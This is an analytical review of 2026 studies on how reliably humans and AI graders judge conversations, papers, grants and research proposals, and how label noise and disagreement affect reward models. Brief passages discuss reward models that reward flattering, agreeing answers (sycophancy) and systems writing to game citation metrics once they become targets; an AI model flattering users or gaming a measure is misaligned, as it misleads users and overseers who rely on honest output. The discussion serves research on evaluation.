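*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) presents UPHELD, a collection of conversations written by professional script writers. Language models wrote alternatives to individual turns, and five people judged how closely each alternative matched the original in content and style and whether it was a reasonable reply. The average kappa between the judges was 0.33, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the items.

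Subasic and colleagues compared automated graders with the most common label from five human graders. A grader that answered yes or no matched that label 76% of the time when two of the five people had chosen it, 80% when three or four had, and 93% when all five had. A grader that used a five-point scale matched it 34%, 38% and 63% of the time, respectively.

We would expect the increase if some items are harder to judge, but the 63% is a problem for the five-point grader. When five people give the same score, human disagreement can't explain why the grader gives a different one. An average over all the items would hide this failure because it would include items on which no grader could do well.

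The 93% may overstate how well the yes-or-no grader performs. To check that people were paying attention, the researchers included random replies and close rewordings of the original, and people agreed most on these. The unanimous group therefore probably contains many of the easiest items. A developer who keeps only unanimous items gets cleaner labels but learns little about how the grader will handle difficult cases.

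### A second reviewer as the benchmark

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, calculated a human benchmark from the reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. When one reviewer had scored one paper above another, a second reviewer's scores put them in the same order 61.0% of the time, excluding ties. The figure for journal manuscripts is the same.

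They tested AI on a different task. Language models proposed hypotheses based on recent papers, and 6,749 scientists rated hypotheses derived from their own papers for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. The researchers then checked how often automated graders put two hypotheses in the same order as the scientist had. Three models that had received no special training agreed with the scientists on 30% to 55% of pairs when they scored each hypothesis separately. When they compared the two directly, they agreed on 53% to 61%. Their separate scores were often nearly identical, which makes it hard to pick a winner, so the format of the question accounted for much of their apparent failure. (The models date from 2025 and are now well behind the best.)

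Bao and colleagues also trained a smaller model on the scientists' ratings. It agreed with scientists whose ratings were not in its training data on 62% to 69% of pairs in biology and 62% to 67% in social science. They say this closes the gap with the consistency of human reviewers, but the two figures don't measure the same thing. The human figure comes from pairs of conference papers, which usually had different reviewers, so a harsh reviewer for one paper could reverse the order. Each pair of hypotheses was rated by a single scientist, whose harshness cancels out. Comparing the trained model with people would require a second scientist to rate the same hypotheses.

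Predicting these ratings also differs somewhat from judging the hypotheses well. Scientists rated hypotheses that resembled their own as more feasible and more probable. They may know that their line of research is sound, or they may be attached to it. In either case, a model that learned this preference would agree with them more often.

### Models against journal editors

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, tested people and models against the tier of journal that had published an article, a standard that did not come from the people in the test. They summarised the research question and theory of 120 recent management articles, without methods or results, and asked which of four tiers each article had appeared in. They had trained their models on the publication records of 4,479 other articles.

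| Who judged | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Best model trained on publication records | 59.2% |
| Majority vote of editors | 41.6% |
| Single editor | 36.2% |
| Eleven leading models without this training | 31.1% |
| Guessing | 25% |

The 48 editors and editorial board members had a kappa of only 0.047. If they used the four tiers about equally, two of them would have chosen the same tier 28 or 29% of the time. A model could therefore have passed a human-parity test by agreeing with them slightly more often than a random guess would. The trained models did much better than the editors on the question itself, which shows that human agreement does little to limit what a grader can learn from other evidence.

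The editors' 41.6% leaves out 31 articles on which their vote was tied. Even if every tie had gone to the correct tier, they would have been right on 68 of the 120 articles, or 57%, still just below the best model. A larger panel might have done better, since most articles had only about three votes, but more votes alone would probably not have closed the gap with the best model. A panel of 174 junior researchers, with about 21 votes per article, reached 40.8%.

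The comparison also favours the models because they had seen thousands of labelled examples in exactly this format, while the editors had to judge summaries that omitted most of what they normally read. Journals choose articles partly for their data and execution, which the summaries left out. A journal's tier is also an imperfect measure of an idea's quality, because some journals prefer certain topics or ways of framing a question, and a model can learn these preferences without being able to recognise good research. When Gong and colleagues shortened the summaries to brief statements of the idea, one trained model's score fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, although a larger model's fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%.

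Trained models also beat untrained ones in seven other social sciences, where the best scores ranged from 55% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. Those fields had no human panels, so the finding that models outperformed editors applies only to management.

### Consistency without correctness

Automated graders can be more consistent than people. *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) imitated the NeurIPS experiments with committees of language models. Each model reviewed a set of conference papers using a long list of criteria, then compared the papers in pairs, up to 20,000 times in all. The top quarter counted as accepted. Many pairs of AI committees disagreed on a smaller share of papers than the human committees had (23% and 26%). Disagreement was lowest between models from the same developer.

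The AI committees had the advantage of shared criteria, and each of their rankings drew on about 15 comparisons per paper, whereas a human committee had three or four reviewers. Their rankings were informative, since papers with higher ratings were more likely to have been accepted by the actual conferences.

But some committees from different developers disagreed more often than random committees would have. When each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, random committees disagree on 37.5% of them on average. Two committees that disagree more often than this can't both be close to the truth, however reliably each reproduces its own decisions. An author whose paper they disagreed on would see only one committee's consistent verdict and couldn't tell that the other consistently reached the opposite one.

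In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) found an even wider gap between consistency and agreement with people. Two small language models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each scored 300 answers three times from 0 to 100. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen for 92.3%. Nine people also scored the answers, and the correlation between pairs of them averaged 0.967. The models' correlations with the people's average score were only 0.275 and 0.340.

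Because the people's average was almost perfectly reliable, the square-root limit was close to 1, and human disagreement can't account for the models' low correlations. The models had very little occasion noise, so averaging more runs of the same model would achieve almost nothing. But each model had strong biases of its own on particular answers. The models also scored answers too high overall, by 23 points for LLaMA and 9.5 for Qwen, but that does not affect the correlations.

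Both graders are small models from 2024, and the answers came from the much older and weaker GPT-2, so the low correlations are weak evidence about the best graders of late 2026. The people also agreed with each other far more than other studies have found for overall quality. Even with newer models, repeating a grader's verdicts measures only its occasion noise, so a developer who wants to know whether the verdicts are right has to compare them with something else.

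### Later outcomes as a standard

One alternative to human labels is to wait for the outcome of the work. Gong and colleagues note that AI has advanced fastest where the outcome is immediate, as when a computer runs a program against tests or verifies a proof. For these tasks, a developer can measure a grader's accuracy directly, regardless of how often people would have agreed.

Research papers have no such check, but their citations can be counted. Zhao and colleagues searched for review criteria that would predict how many influential citations a paper received within a year. Forecasts based on the original reviewers' scores were off by about 5.0 citations on average, only slightly better than the 5.3 error from predicting the same number for every paper. Forecasts based on the best AI-generated criteria were off by less than 2.0.

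The size of this improvement is uncertain because the figures are inconsistent. The average paper in the data had 2.07 influential citations. Predicting that average for every paper would give an average error of at most 4.14, because no paper can fall more than 2.07 below the average and the errors above and below it balance. An average error of 5.3 would require the test papers to have far more citations than the rest. The language models' training data may also have included information about some of the papers, since the conferences took place between 2023 and 2025.

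Even accurate forecasts of citations would be a flawed measure of quality, because citations also depend on the popularity of a topic. Zhao and colleagues add that they depend on a paper's timing and its promotion on social media, and warn that authors and AI systems would start writing to score well on the measure once it became a target. Gong and colleagues prefer publication records because citations arrive years after an editor has to decide. But a journal's tier reflects human decisions, so a model trained on journal tiers learns the combined judgement of many editors and reviewers, including any bias they share.

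An outcome can be useful without being perfect. Luck in citations, like random mistakes in human verdicts, shrinks the better grader's lead but doesn't reverse it, given enough papers. An outcome is misleading when it is wrong in the same direction as the grader. A grader that favoured fashionable topics would score too well against citations, much as one that favours confident writing scores too well against human labels if people favour it too.

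Human labels and outcomes are most informative together, provided they have different weaknesses. If an automated grader agrees with experts and also predicts which papers other laboratories replicate, the agreement is less likely to come from a shared taste for good writing. For a legal memo or a slide presentation, there may never be a useful outcome to compare against. A developer can still create some items with a known answer, for example by changing one figure in a correct spreadsheet, and check whether the grader and the experts each notice the error.

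## Training on preferences that people do not share

An automated grader that copies people's mistakes produces misleading scores, and a reward model that copies them also passes them on to the AI system that developers train on its scores. Preference data also contains disagreements that aren't mistakes.

### From choices to rewards

Most reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have rewards *a* and *b*, the chance that a person prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

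*P = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))*

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every reward would not change the probabilities. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula.

If 60 out of 100 people choose A, the gap that fits best is

*a − b = ln(P / (1 − P)) = ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41*

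Most pairs in a real dataset have only one label, so the reward model has to estimate such gaps by generalising from similar pairs.

### Unsure people and divided people

A 60/40 split can arise in two ways. Everyone may be unsure and choose A 60% of the time, or 60% of people may firmly prefer A while 40% firmly prefer B. The formula gives the same gap in both cases.

| | Everyone is unsure | People are divided |
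|---|---|---|
| Share of choices for A | 60% | 60% |
| Reward gap | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Two people agree | 52% | 52% |
| One person makes the same choice twice | 52% | 100% |

Only the last row differs, and a developer can fill it in only by showing people the same pair again after they have forgotten their first choice. Real groups will usually fall in between. If people repeated their own choice 76% of the time, halfway from 52% to 100%, then half of the variance in choices would come from lasting differences between people and half from each person's inconsistency.

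When 60% of labels favour response A over response B, the graders may be unsure or divided. If every grader is unsure and picks A 60% of the time, more labels help, because the majority of 101 labels favours A about 98% of the time. If 60% of people prefer A and the rest prefer B, more labels measure the split more precisely, but 40% of people will still get an answer they don't want. The developer then has to decide whose preference counts, or give different people different answers.

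Repeating pairs does not reveal why people differ. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each would judge repeated pairs consistently, but clearer instructions might end their disagreement.

### Random and systematic errors

If people accidentally swap 20% of their labels, at the same rate for every pair, the errors pull every split towards 50%, as they do with win rates. The reward model therefore learns the smaller gaps in this table.

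| True share preferring A | True gap | Share in the data | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 68% | 0.75 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 77% | 1.21 |

When people swap some of their labels, all the gaps between answers shrink but stay in the same order. The gaps disappear only when people swap half of their labels. The order is less reliable for answers that nobody compared directly, because large gaps shrink by a greater proportion than small ones. The sum of two small gaps can then exceed a large gap that used to be bigger.

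Systematic errors change what the model is rewarded for. If graders in effect add one point of reward to every flattering answer, a flattering answer that is half a point worse than one that doesn't flatter will win 62% of comparisons. As with graders' preference for long answers, collecting more labels would not remove the bias.

However, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that people can prefer answers that agree with them in nearly every comparison even when the reward model gives those answers a lower average reward than answers that disagree. Suppose disagreeing answers have a reward of 0, 95% of agreeing answers have a reward of 3, and the other 5% have a reward of −80. Agreeing answers would win about 90% of comparisons, but their average reward would be −1.15. A developer who wants to know whether a reward model favours agreeing answers therefore needs to check its scores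 as well as the labels.

### Experiments with faulty labels

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two small reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of preference judgements, after swapping between 0 and 50% of the labels. The average reward gap halved with 16% of labels swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. If the models had followed the formula exactly, the gaps would have halved by 25% at the latest, so the larger model's result must also depend on how it learns. Accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the reward model prefers the same answer as the label, fell by only 0.9 points with 10% of labels swapped, and for the smaller model it stayed above 61% with up to 30% swapped.

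This is what one would expect if random errors shrink gaps but keep their order. But the reward models did not simply become indifferent as the labels got worse. With half the labels swapped, the data contained no information about preferences, yet the smaller model's rewards still rose with an answer's length. When Wu used such a model to pick the best of up to 64 answers, its picks were no better than random ones, although its own scores for them kept rising. (Wu measured quality with the reward model trained on unswapped labels, so people might have judged the picks differently.)

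Wu also swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, and this nearly destroyed what the reward models had learned. The smaller model changed its choice on 40% of pairs, compared with 23% when Wu swapped the 30% with the largest gaps. Wu concludes that errors on close pairs, where people err most, are especially harmful. But the experiment reversed all of these labels, while people who guessed would reverse only about half of them and do less damage.

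*Beyond Binary Preferences* also found that reward models tolerate a fair amount of random error. When the 2026 study replaced a quarter of its labels with random ones, about half of which would have been right anyway, accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell from 84.3% to 80.4%. A systematic shift in the labels had less effect, leaving accuracy between 80.8% and 84.6%. Systematic errors can still do harm if they favour a particular kind of answer, as a taste for flattery does, but a shift that affects all pairs alike doesn't do this.

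Removing pairs that graders disagree on may do little to improve a reward model. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), three people judged which of two chatbot replies was more engaging. The researchers trained one reward model only on pairs where all three agreed, and another on every pair, using one of the three labels chosen at random. On unanimous test pairs, the first model was 70.9% accurate and the second was 71.0% accurate. The second model's labels were less reliable, but there were more of them, which may have compensated. The researchers caution that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement.

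*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) supports that caution. It trained models on problems with known solutions and rewarded them directly for matching the recorded answer. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong recorded answers rose, and was measurably lower even at 20 to 30%. When half the recorded answers were wrong, training methods designed to resist errors still did 3.1 to 7.3% worse than an ordinary method with correct answers.

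### How many preference labels are wrong

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the share of noisy labels in three public datasets of human preferences at 3.6% for HelpSteer, 39% for HH-RLHF and 48% for SHP.

The estimate that 39% of HH-RLHF labels are noisy is hard to believe if noisy means wrong. Wu cites 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the people who labelled the data. If 39% of the labels were wrong, even researchers who never made a mistake would agree with only 61% of them. If the researchers and labellers were equally accurate and made independent errors, 63% agreement would mean that about 25% of the labels were wrong. The 39% may therefore include labels that were unusual but not wrong.

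In a simulation, researchers can compare people's choices with a known reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) did this for a robot hand manipulating a pen and found that people's labels contradicted the reward in 60% of cases in one dataset and 55% in another. The paper calls this noise, but random labels would contradict the reward only 50% of the time. Unless the excess is due to chance, people were judging something other than what the reward measured, such as how natural the movement looked, and averaging more of their labels would make the result worse.

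### Whether people agree with themselves

Widely used preference datasets almost never ask the same person to rate the same answer twice. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore looked for pairs of similar prompts from the same person in PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbots' answers. They counted a conflict when the person's scores for the two prompts differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The median participant had conflicting scores on 56.4% of these pairs. The researchers take this as a sign that inconsistency is routine.

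But people were scoring answers, and two answers to the same prompt can differ greatly in quality. The researchers list 136 conflicts in detail. The prompts were identical in 135 of them, but the answers were identical in only 65, and only 44 of those 65 involved answers from the same model. In the 71 conflicts where the answers differed, the person may have liked one answer better, which is the kind of difference PRISM was meant to record.

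The 136 conflicts came from 683 pairs, a rate of only 19.9%. The median of 56.4% probably comes from a wider pool of 43,933 pairs, for which the researchers report a much closer rate of 54.9%. There, the rate stayed between 54% and 55% whether the prompts were identical or only loosely similar. If unstable judgement were the main cause, conflicts should become rarer as the prompts become more alike. The 56.4% is therefore a poor measure of how often people contradict themselves.

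The 44 conflicts over identical answers are better evidence. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same greeting. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the person probably had no real preference, and that in 14 the person had made one up on the spot. But they don't report how many identical answers received consistent scores, so we can't calculate how often such conflicts occur. The scores may also have depended on which other answers the person had just seen.

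A second dataset, PluriHarms, allows a cleaner test because people rated the prompts themselves for harmfulness. The researchers considered three pairs of prompts to be the same request in different words. A person's scores for the two prompts in a pair were within 15 points 71% of the time, but differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. For one pair, about dangerous changes to a nuclear reactor, the average scores were 80 and 65, so people may have seen a real difference between the prompts. For another, about finding weaknesses in software, the averages were 48 and 49, yet 22% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart. Because the averages were almost the same, much of that variation is probably inconsistency.

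Wu had fifty people choose between two AI answers and then justify their choice. On some trials, the page showed only the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps, though some may have trusted the page over their memory. The result shows that many people don't remember or defend their choices, but it doesn't show that they would choose differently if asked again.

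Testing that directly would be cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of the items in a task with 10,000 ratings would add $250 to a budget of $5,000.

### Several acceptable answers

Preference judgements make people choose even if both answers are fine. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead asked people to mark each answer separately as acceptable or not. Twenty Malaysians judged AI answers to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work, with three answers per prompt and three people judging each answer. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by two or more people. Chua and colleagues argue that picking a single winner hides this consensus and discards answers that reflect legitimate local views.

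The 79% is not evidence that participants agreed about which answers deserved approval, because participants this lenient would produce a similar figure by chance. They accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If each had accepted answers at random at that rate, 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support.

One winner per prompt is a poor summary of what the study's participants would accept, since they approved more than one answer 70% of the time. A reward model can still give the runner-up nearly the same reward as the winner, but an AI system trained with it may learn to produce only the kind of answer with the highest reward. Chua and colleagues illustrate this with the date of Malaysia's independence. Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963 with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. A system that learned to give only the more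 popular date would leave out part of the history, though an answer that explained both dates might satisfy everyone.

### Objective and subjective pairs

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested how far careful labelling can reduce disagreement. They collected 40 million public preference pairs and had people label a small share of them under a strict protocol, using search engines and AI models. Language models then filtered the rest, guided by these labels.

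To test the process, the researchers labelled the pairs again in several ways and measured agreement with the original human labels.

| Who labelled the pairs again | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models and people | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar labelled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

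The full method improved on people alone by 12 points for objective pairs and 8 for subjective ones. Tools can resolve objective pairs by running a program or looking up a fact, but for subjective pairs, higher agreement shows only that the labels follow the original labellers' standards more closely.

The figures for subjective pairs are also probably higher than they would be for ordinary preferences, because people followed a written guideline for each pair and discarded pairs when they couldn't tell which answer was better. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this process may not fully capture minority preferences. In their early experiments, reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant cues such as text formatting.

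### Error, information or conflict

Researchers treat disagreement as an error to remove, as information to model, or as a conflict to settle by an explicit rule. A single dataset can contain pairs that suit each approach.

The best argument for removing disagreement is that it improves reward models. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs barely improved Skywork's reward model, while adding filtered ones improved it steadily. The filtered data also helped to predict what ordinary people like. On a test of real users' votes between chatbot answers, the best Skywork model trained only on filtered pairs matched the users' choice 77% of the time, compared with 64% for the best earlier models of the same type. If the pairs that Liu and colleagues removed had mostly reflected ordinary differences in taste, removing them should not have helped this much.

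*CleanRM* (2026) takes the same approach with less human labour. It assumes that every pair has a true preference and that the chance of a wrong label varies from pair to pair. It then uses a few clean labels to correct the rest. The main difficulty is deciding which labels are clean. Anyone can check whether a program runs, but the clean label for a joke or a political question is the opinion of whoever the developer trusts. Leaving such pairs out doesn't solve the problem, because the reward model will still score jokes and political answers.

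Those who want to model disagreement reply that a reward model's scores should at least reflect when people are divided. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that the reward models of the time favoured one answer about as strongly when people disagreed as when they agreed. Training on majority verdicts encourages this, because a two-to-one vote is recorded as a plain win for the majority's choice. Training on all three labels would give a gap of ln 2, or 0.69, between the rewards for the two answers, but would still not distinguish people who are unsure from people who disagree with each other. A model that predicts each person's choices could make that distinction, and could give different users different answers.

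Personal reward models need far more data, ideally with several people judging each pair and some judgements repeated. Ghafouri and colleagues also object that they assume people have stable preferences. If someone scores the same greeting 10 once and 100 another time, a personal reward model has nothing to learn from the difference. Even if these models predicted everyone's preferences perfectly, the developer would still have to choose what to do when one answer must serve everybody, as with a public information service.

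The case for an explicit rule is that developers already use rules, often without noticing. Ghafouri and colleagues found that leaving out the less consistent half of the PluriHarms participants changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They measured inconsistency by how much a person's scores varied among prompts on the same theme, so someone who distinguished mild requests from dangerous ones could look inconsistent. The participants they left out were also more permissive, by 13 points on average, so a step that looks like quality control also gave stricter people more say.

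The choice of rule can change which answer wins. In this invented example, 60% of users and 40% of users value three answers differently.

| Answer | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 6.4 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 |

A majority vote picks A, the highest average picks B, and a rule that protects the worst-off group picks C. A Bradley-Terry model trained on these users' choices would also put A first, because the 60% outvote the other 40% in every comparison. Its scores would not reflect that A is worthless to the 40%, because a choice between two answers doesn't record how strongly a person prefers one.

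An explicit rule therefore needs information about how strongly people feel, which preference judgements leave out and which is hard to compare between people. Users could exaggerate to get their way. A rule that protects the worst-off group could also let a small group with extreme demands decide the outcome for everyone. Someone has to choose the rule and define the groups, and people who disagree about the answers may well disagree about those choices too.

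## Ways to raise agreement, and what they cost

Adding graders makes the average score more reliable, but each grader's score remains as unreliable as before. Evaluators therefore also look for ways to make individual graders agree more. Some methods change how graders judge, while others change what they are asked to judge, which can raise agreement without making anyone a better grader.

### Feedback to graders

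If graders differ because some are harsher than others, showing them how their scores compare with their colleagues' might help. The Foundation Dam tested this in 2018 by randomly assigning 23 of its reviewers to general feedback and 19 to individual feedback (*Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*).

Reviewers in the general group got a one-page report showing how many applications the committee had scored in the previous round and how those scores were distributed. Reviewers in the individual group also saw their own average and distribution beside the committee's. They got a second report ten days before the deadline, when they had finished an average of 70% of their reviews and could still change their scores.

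| | General, 2017 | General, 2018 | Individual, 2017 | Individual, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between two reviewers (scale of 1 to 10) | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| ICC, mean of two reviewers | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Same verdict on eligibility | 86% | 93% | 83% | 84% |

The gap between reviewers' scores shrank by 0.17 points more in the group that got individual feedback than in the other group (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.42), so the trial found no clear benefit but didn't rule out a modest one. Both groups improved, but there was no group without feedback, so we can't tell whether the improvement came from the reports or from experience. About half of the improvement came from scores becoming less spread out, which narrows the gap between reviewers even if they agree no better about which applications are best.

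Agreement was poor throughout. In 2017, two reviewers' scores differed by 2.1 points on average, compared with about 2.3 for two scores drawn at random from the same distribution.

Feedback of this sort can reduce level noise, but there was little to remove. In the larger Norwegian study of grant reviews, correcting for every reviewer's severity reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. A chart of a reviewer's scores can't show which applications they misjudged, and it can mislead a reviewer who gave low scores because the applications were weak. Dam advised reviewers who had found many applications ineligible to reconsider, whether or not they had been right.

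The trial report also describes an experiment by Sattler and colleagues, in which an 11-minute training video produced an ICC of 0.89, compared with 0.61 for written information. But participants had to assign the right scores to descriptions that matched particular points on the scale, instead of reviewing applications, so the experiment left out the difficult part of reviewing.

### Discussion

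Discussion can correct errors that feedback on scores can't, such as when one reviewer has overlooked a control group. But reviewers also influence each other when they talk, so a fair test has to compare their verdicts with those of people who didn't take part in the discussion.

*Your comments are meaner than your score* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) made this comparison with the four simulated NIH panels. Each panel's members came to agree with each other but not with the other panels. Carnes and Pier also report that the more a panel's members converged, the less the panels agreed with each other (a correlation of −0.61).

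Averaging the scores without a meeting should have done slightly better than the meetings did. Before the meetings, individual reviewers had an alpha of 0.08, which implies a reliability of 0.21 for the mean of three. After the meetings, alpha between panels was −0.05. With only 25 applications, the difference could be chance, but there is no sign that meeting worked better than averaging. Discussion may have replaced each reviewer's pattern noise with pattern noise shared by the whole panel.

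Real review meetings often change scores very little. Three reviewers separately scored each of 24,897 applications to the European Union's Marie Curie programme, then met to settle on a joint score. Pina and colleagues found a correlation of 0.957 between the joint scores and the averages of the separate ones. The two differed by at least ten points out of 100 for only 1.5% of applications. Even where one reviewer had clearly disagreed with the other two, the correlation was 0.913. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates from other programmes that discussion changes the funding outcome for 10 to 13% of applications.

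A joint score also hides the original disagreement. Two applications may both receive an 80, one because all three reviewers gave it 80 and the other because they gave it 60, 85 and 95. A funder that keeps only the joint scores can't tell which applications the reviewers disagreed about.

*Peer review of health research funding proposals* describes a national funder's first round, in which patients and other stakeholders reviewed applications alongside scientists. Agreement seemed to improve after discussion, and scientists and non-scientists ended up with similar scores. But in surveys and focus groups, participants raised concerns about a hierarchy among reviewers, so some of the agreement may have come from deference. The funder had no second panel for comparison.

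### Narrower criteria

Evaluators can also replace a broad question with one that leaves less to interpretation. Dam's reviewers first answered yes or no to whether an application was eligible for the programme, then scored its quality. Two reviewers gave the same answer on eligibility 83 to 93% of the time, but their quality scores were within a point of each other only about half the time.

The narrower question was not really more reliable. Reviewers agreed often because they considered most applications eligible. In the trial's 2,398 pairs of reviews, both reviewers said yes 2,038 times, both said no 43 times, and they disagreed 317 times. That is 87% agreement, but chance alone would produce 85%, so kappa is only 0.14. When one reviewer called an application ineligible, the other usually accepted it. The programme covered health, coping, quality of life and social participation, so reviewers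 could easily disagree about what belonged in it. The pass-or-fail criteria in MKA worked much better because graders could check them directly against the work.

Graders asked to score several criteria may not judge each one separately. Reviewers of Marie Curie applications scored four or five criteria, including scientific quality, training and impact, and the funder calculated the total from these. Pina and colleagues found that the criterion scores mostly reflected each reviewer's overall opinion, so a reviewer who liked an application tended to score it highly on everything.

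When criteria work, they reduce pattern noise because the person who wrote them, rather than each grader, decides what matters. Any mistake that person makes becomes a bias that all the graders share. Suppose a rubric for AI-written research reports gives points for a control condition, a justified sample size and a list of limitations. A report that has all of these but answers a pointless question will get full marks from every grader.

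### Comparison in place of rating

Graders who compare items don't need to agree on what a 7 means. Comparing also cancels out how harsh a grader is and any drift in their standards between sessions. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, measured how much comparison helps by having online workers judge how positive or negative 3,207 English words and phrases were.

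In one version, twenty workers rated each term from −4 to 4. In the other, workers saw four terms at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative, a method called *best-worst scaling*. These two choices determine five of the six pairwise comparisons among the four terms. A term's score was the percentage of times workers picked it as most positive minus the percentage of times they picked it as most negative.

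When workers using the rating scale rated 180 terms a second time, minutes to days later, they changed their own ratings in 37% of cases, by an average of 1.27 points. Changes were more common after longer intervals.

To measure reliability, Kiritchenko and Mohammad repeatedly split the answers into random halves and compared the rankings from each half. With the same total number of answers, the average correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30% as many answers.

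But each best-worst answer requires a worker to read four terms. When both methods reached 0.95, each half of the data had ten ratings per term, while each term had appeared in about twelve best-worst questions. The methods were therefore about equally reliable for the number of times workers had to read each term. Reading a word takes almost no time, so best-worst scaling probably saved effort here. It would save much less for long reports, because reading them is most of the work.

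Comparison had a clearer advantage for confusing phrases. For positive phrases that contain a negative word, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation between halves was 0.79 with best-worst scaling and 0.17 with ratings. Four times as many ratings would have raised the ratings' correlation only to about 0.45.

Comparisons don't show whether any item is good enough. A best-worst question has a winner even when all four items are terrible, so a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs an absolute standard. Comparison also leaves most pattern noise in place. The astronomers who ranked telescope proposals didn't have to use a scale, yet they agreed on only 56 to 57% of pairs.

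### Keeping only the clear cases in TASTE

Evaluators can also discard the items or verdicts that graders are unsure about. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) combined this with discussion to build a test of how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. They wanted labels that researchers would agree on, so they checked how much each step raised agreement.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal independently and stated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. They had about six minutes per proposal for scoring and four for discussion.

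Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair. The two pairs had not discussed the proposals with each other, so discussion could not have raised the agreement between them. The table covers proposals that answered the same question.

| Preferences included | Agreement with the other pair | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 370 |
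| All, after discussion | 49% | 353 |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% | 76 |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 65 |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% | 19 |

The initial 53% is lower than the 61% found among journal reviewers. The proposals were probably close in quality, since the same model had written them all and Baig and colleagues had already used automated graders to select the better ones.

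Discussion alone didn't help, though it may have made confident judgements more reliable. The rise from 59% to 68% is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 8 points, and 68% is the highest of six figures, one for each level of confidence before and after discussion. The lowest was 42%, for medium confidence after discussion. There is no obvious reason why moderately confident people should agree less often than chance, so some of the variation among the figures is probably noise.

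The researchers' conversations help explain why discussion achieved so little. In 17% of disagreements, one person had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know of relevant earlier work. A conversation can fix both. But four minutes of discussion is unlikely to change people's expectations, for instance about how well a technique would generalise, which differed in 23% of disagreements, or the weight they gave to importance, tractability and novelty, which differed in 21%.

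For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher had scored them at least two points apart and was strongly confident about both after discussion. The proposals in a pair could answer different questions, which made many more comparisons possible. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances. The final set had 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

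They estimate that other researchers agree with 77% of these labels. For many pairs of proposals, no researcher outside the original discussion had scored both, so they took a score for each proposal at random from the other pair of researchers and compared the two. They could do this for 85 of the 92 pairs. The two scores often came from different people, and some people score more harshly than others, which probably lowered the estimate. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals.

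With 85 independent pairs, the 95% confidence interval around 77% would run from about 68% to 86%. The true uncertainty is greater because the pairs share proposals. If one researcher gave an undeserved 5 to a proposal that appears in ten pairs, that mistake could affect 11% of the labels. Without the limit on appearances, it could have affected 24%. The labels also come from just ten people, who may not represent safety researchers in general.

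The filters also changed the task. Researchers reported strong confidence for fewer than a fifth of the same-question comparisons, so most of the choices they found difficult are missing. Confidence may reflect knowledge of the topic, but it may also reflect temperament, in which case the test gives more weight to the tastes of self-assured people. In 74 of the 92 pairs, the proposals answer different questions, so a researcher may have preferred one because its question seemed more important. The 77% figure therefore describes clear choices between often unrelated proposals. A research manager choosing between three good plans for the same problem should expect much less agreement.

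### How AI models did on TASTE

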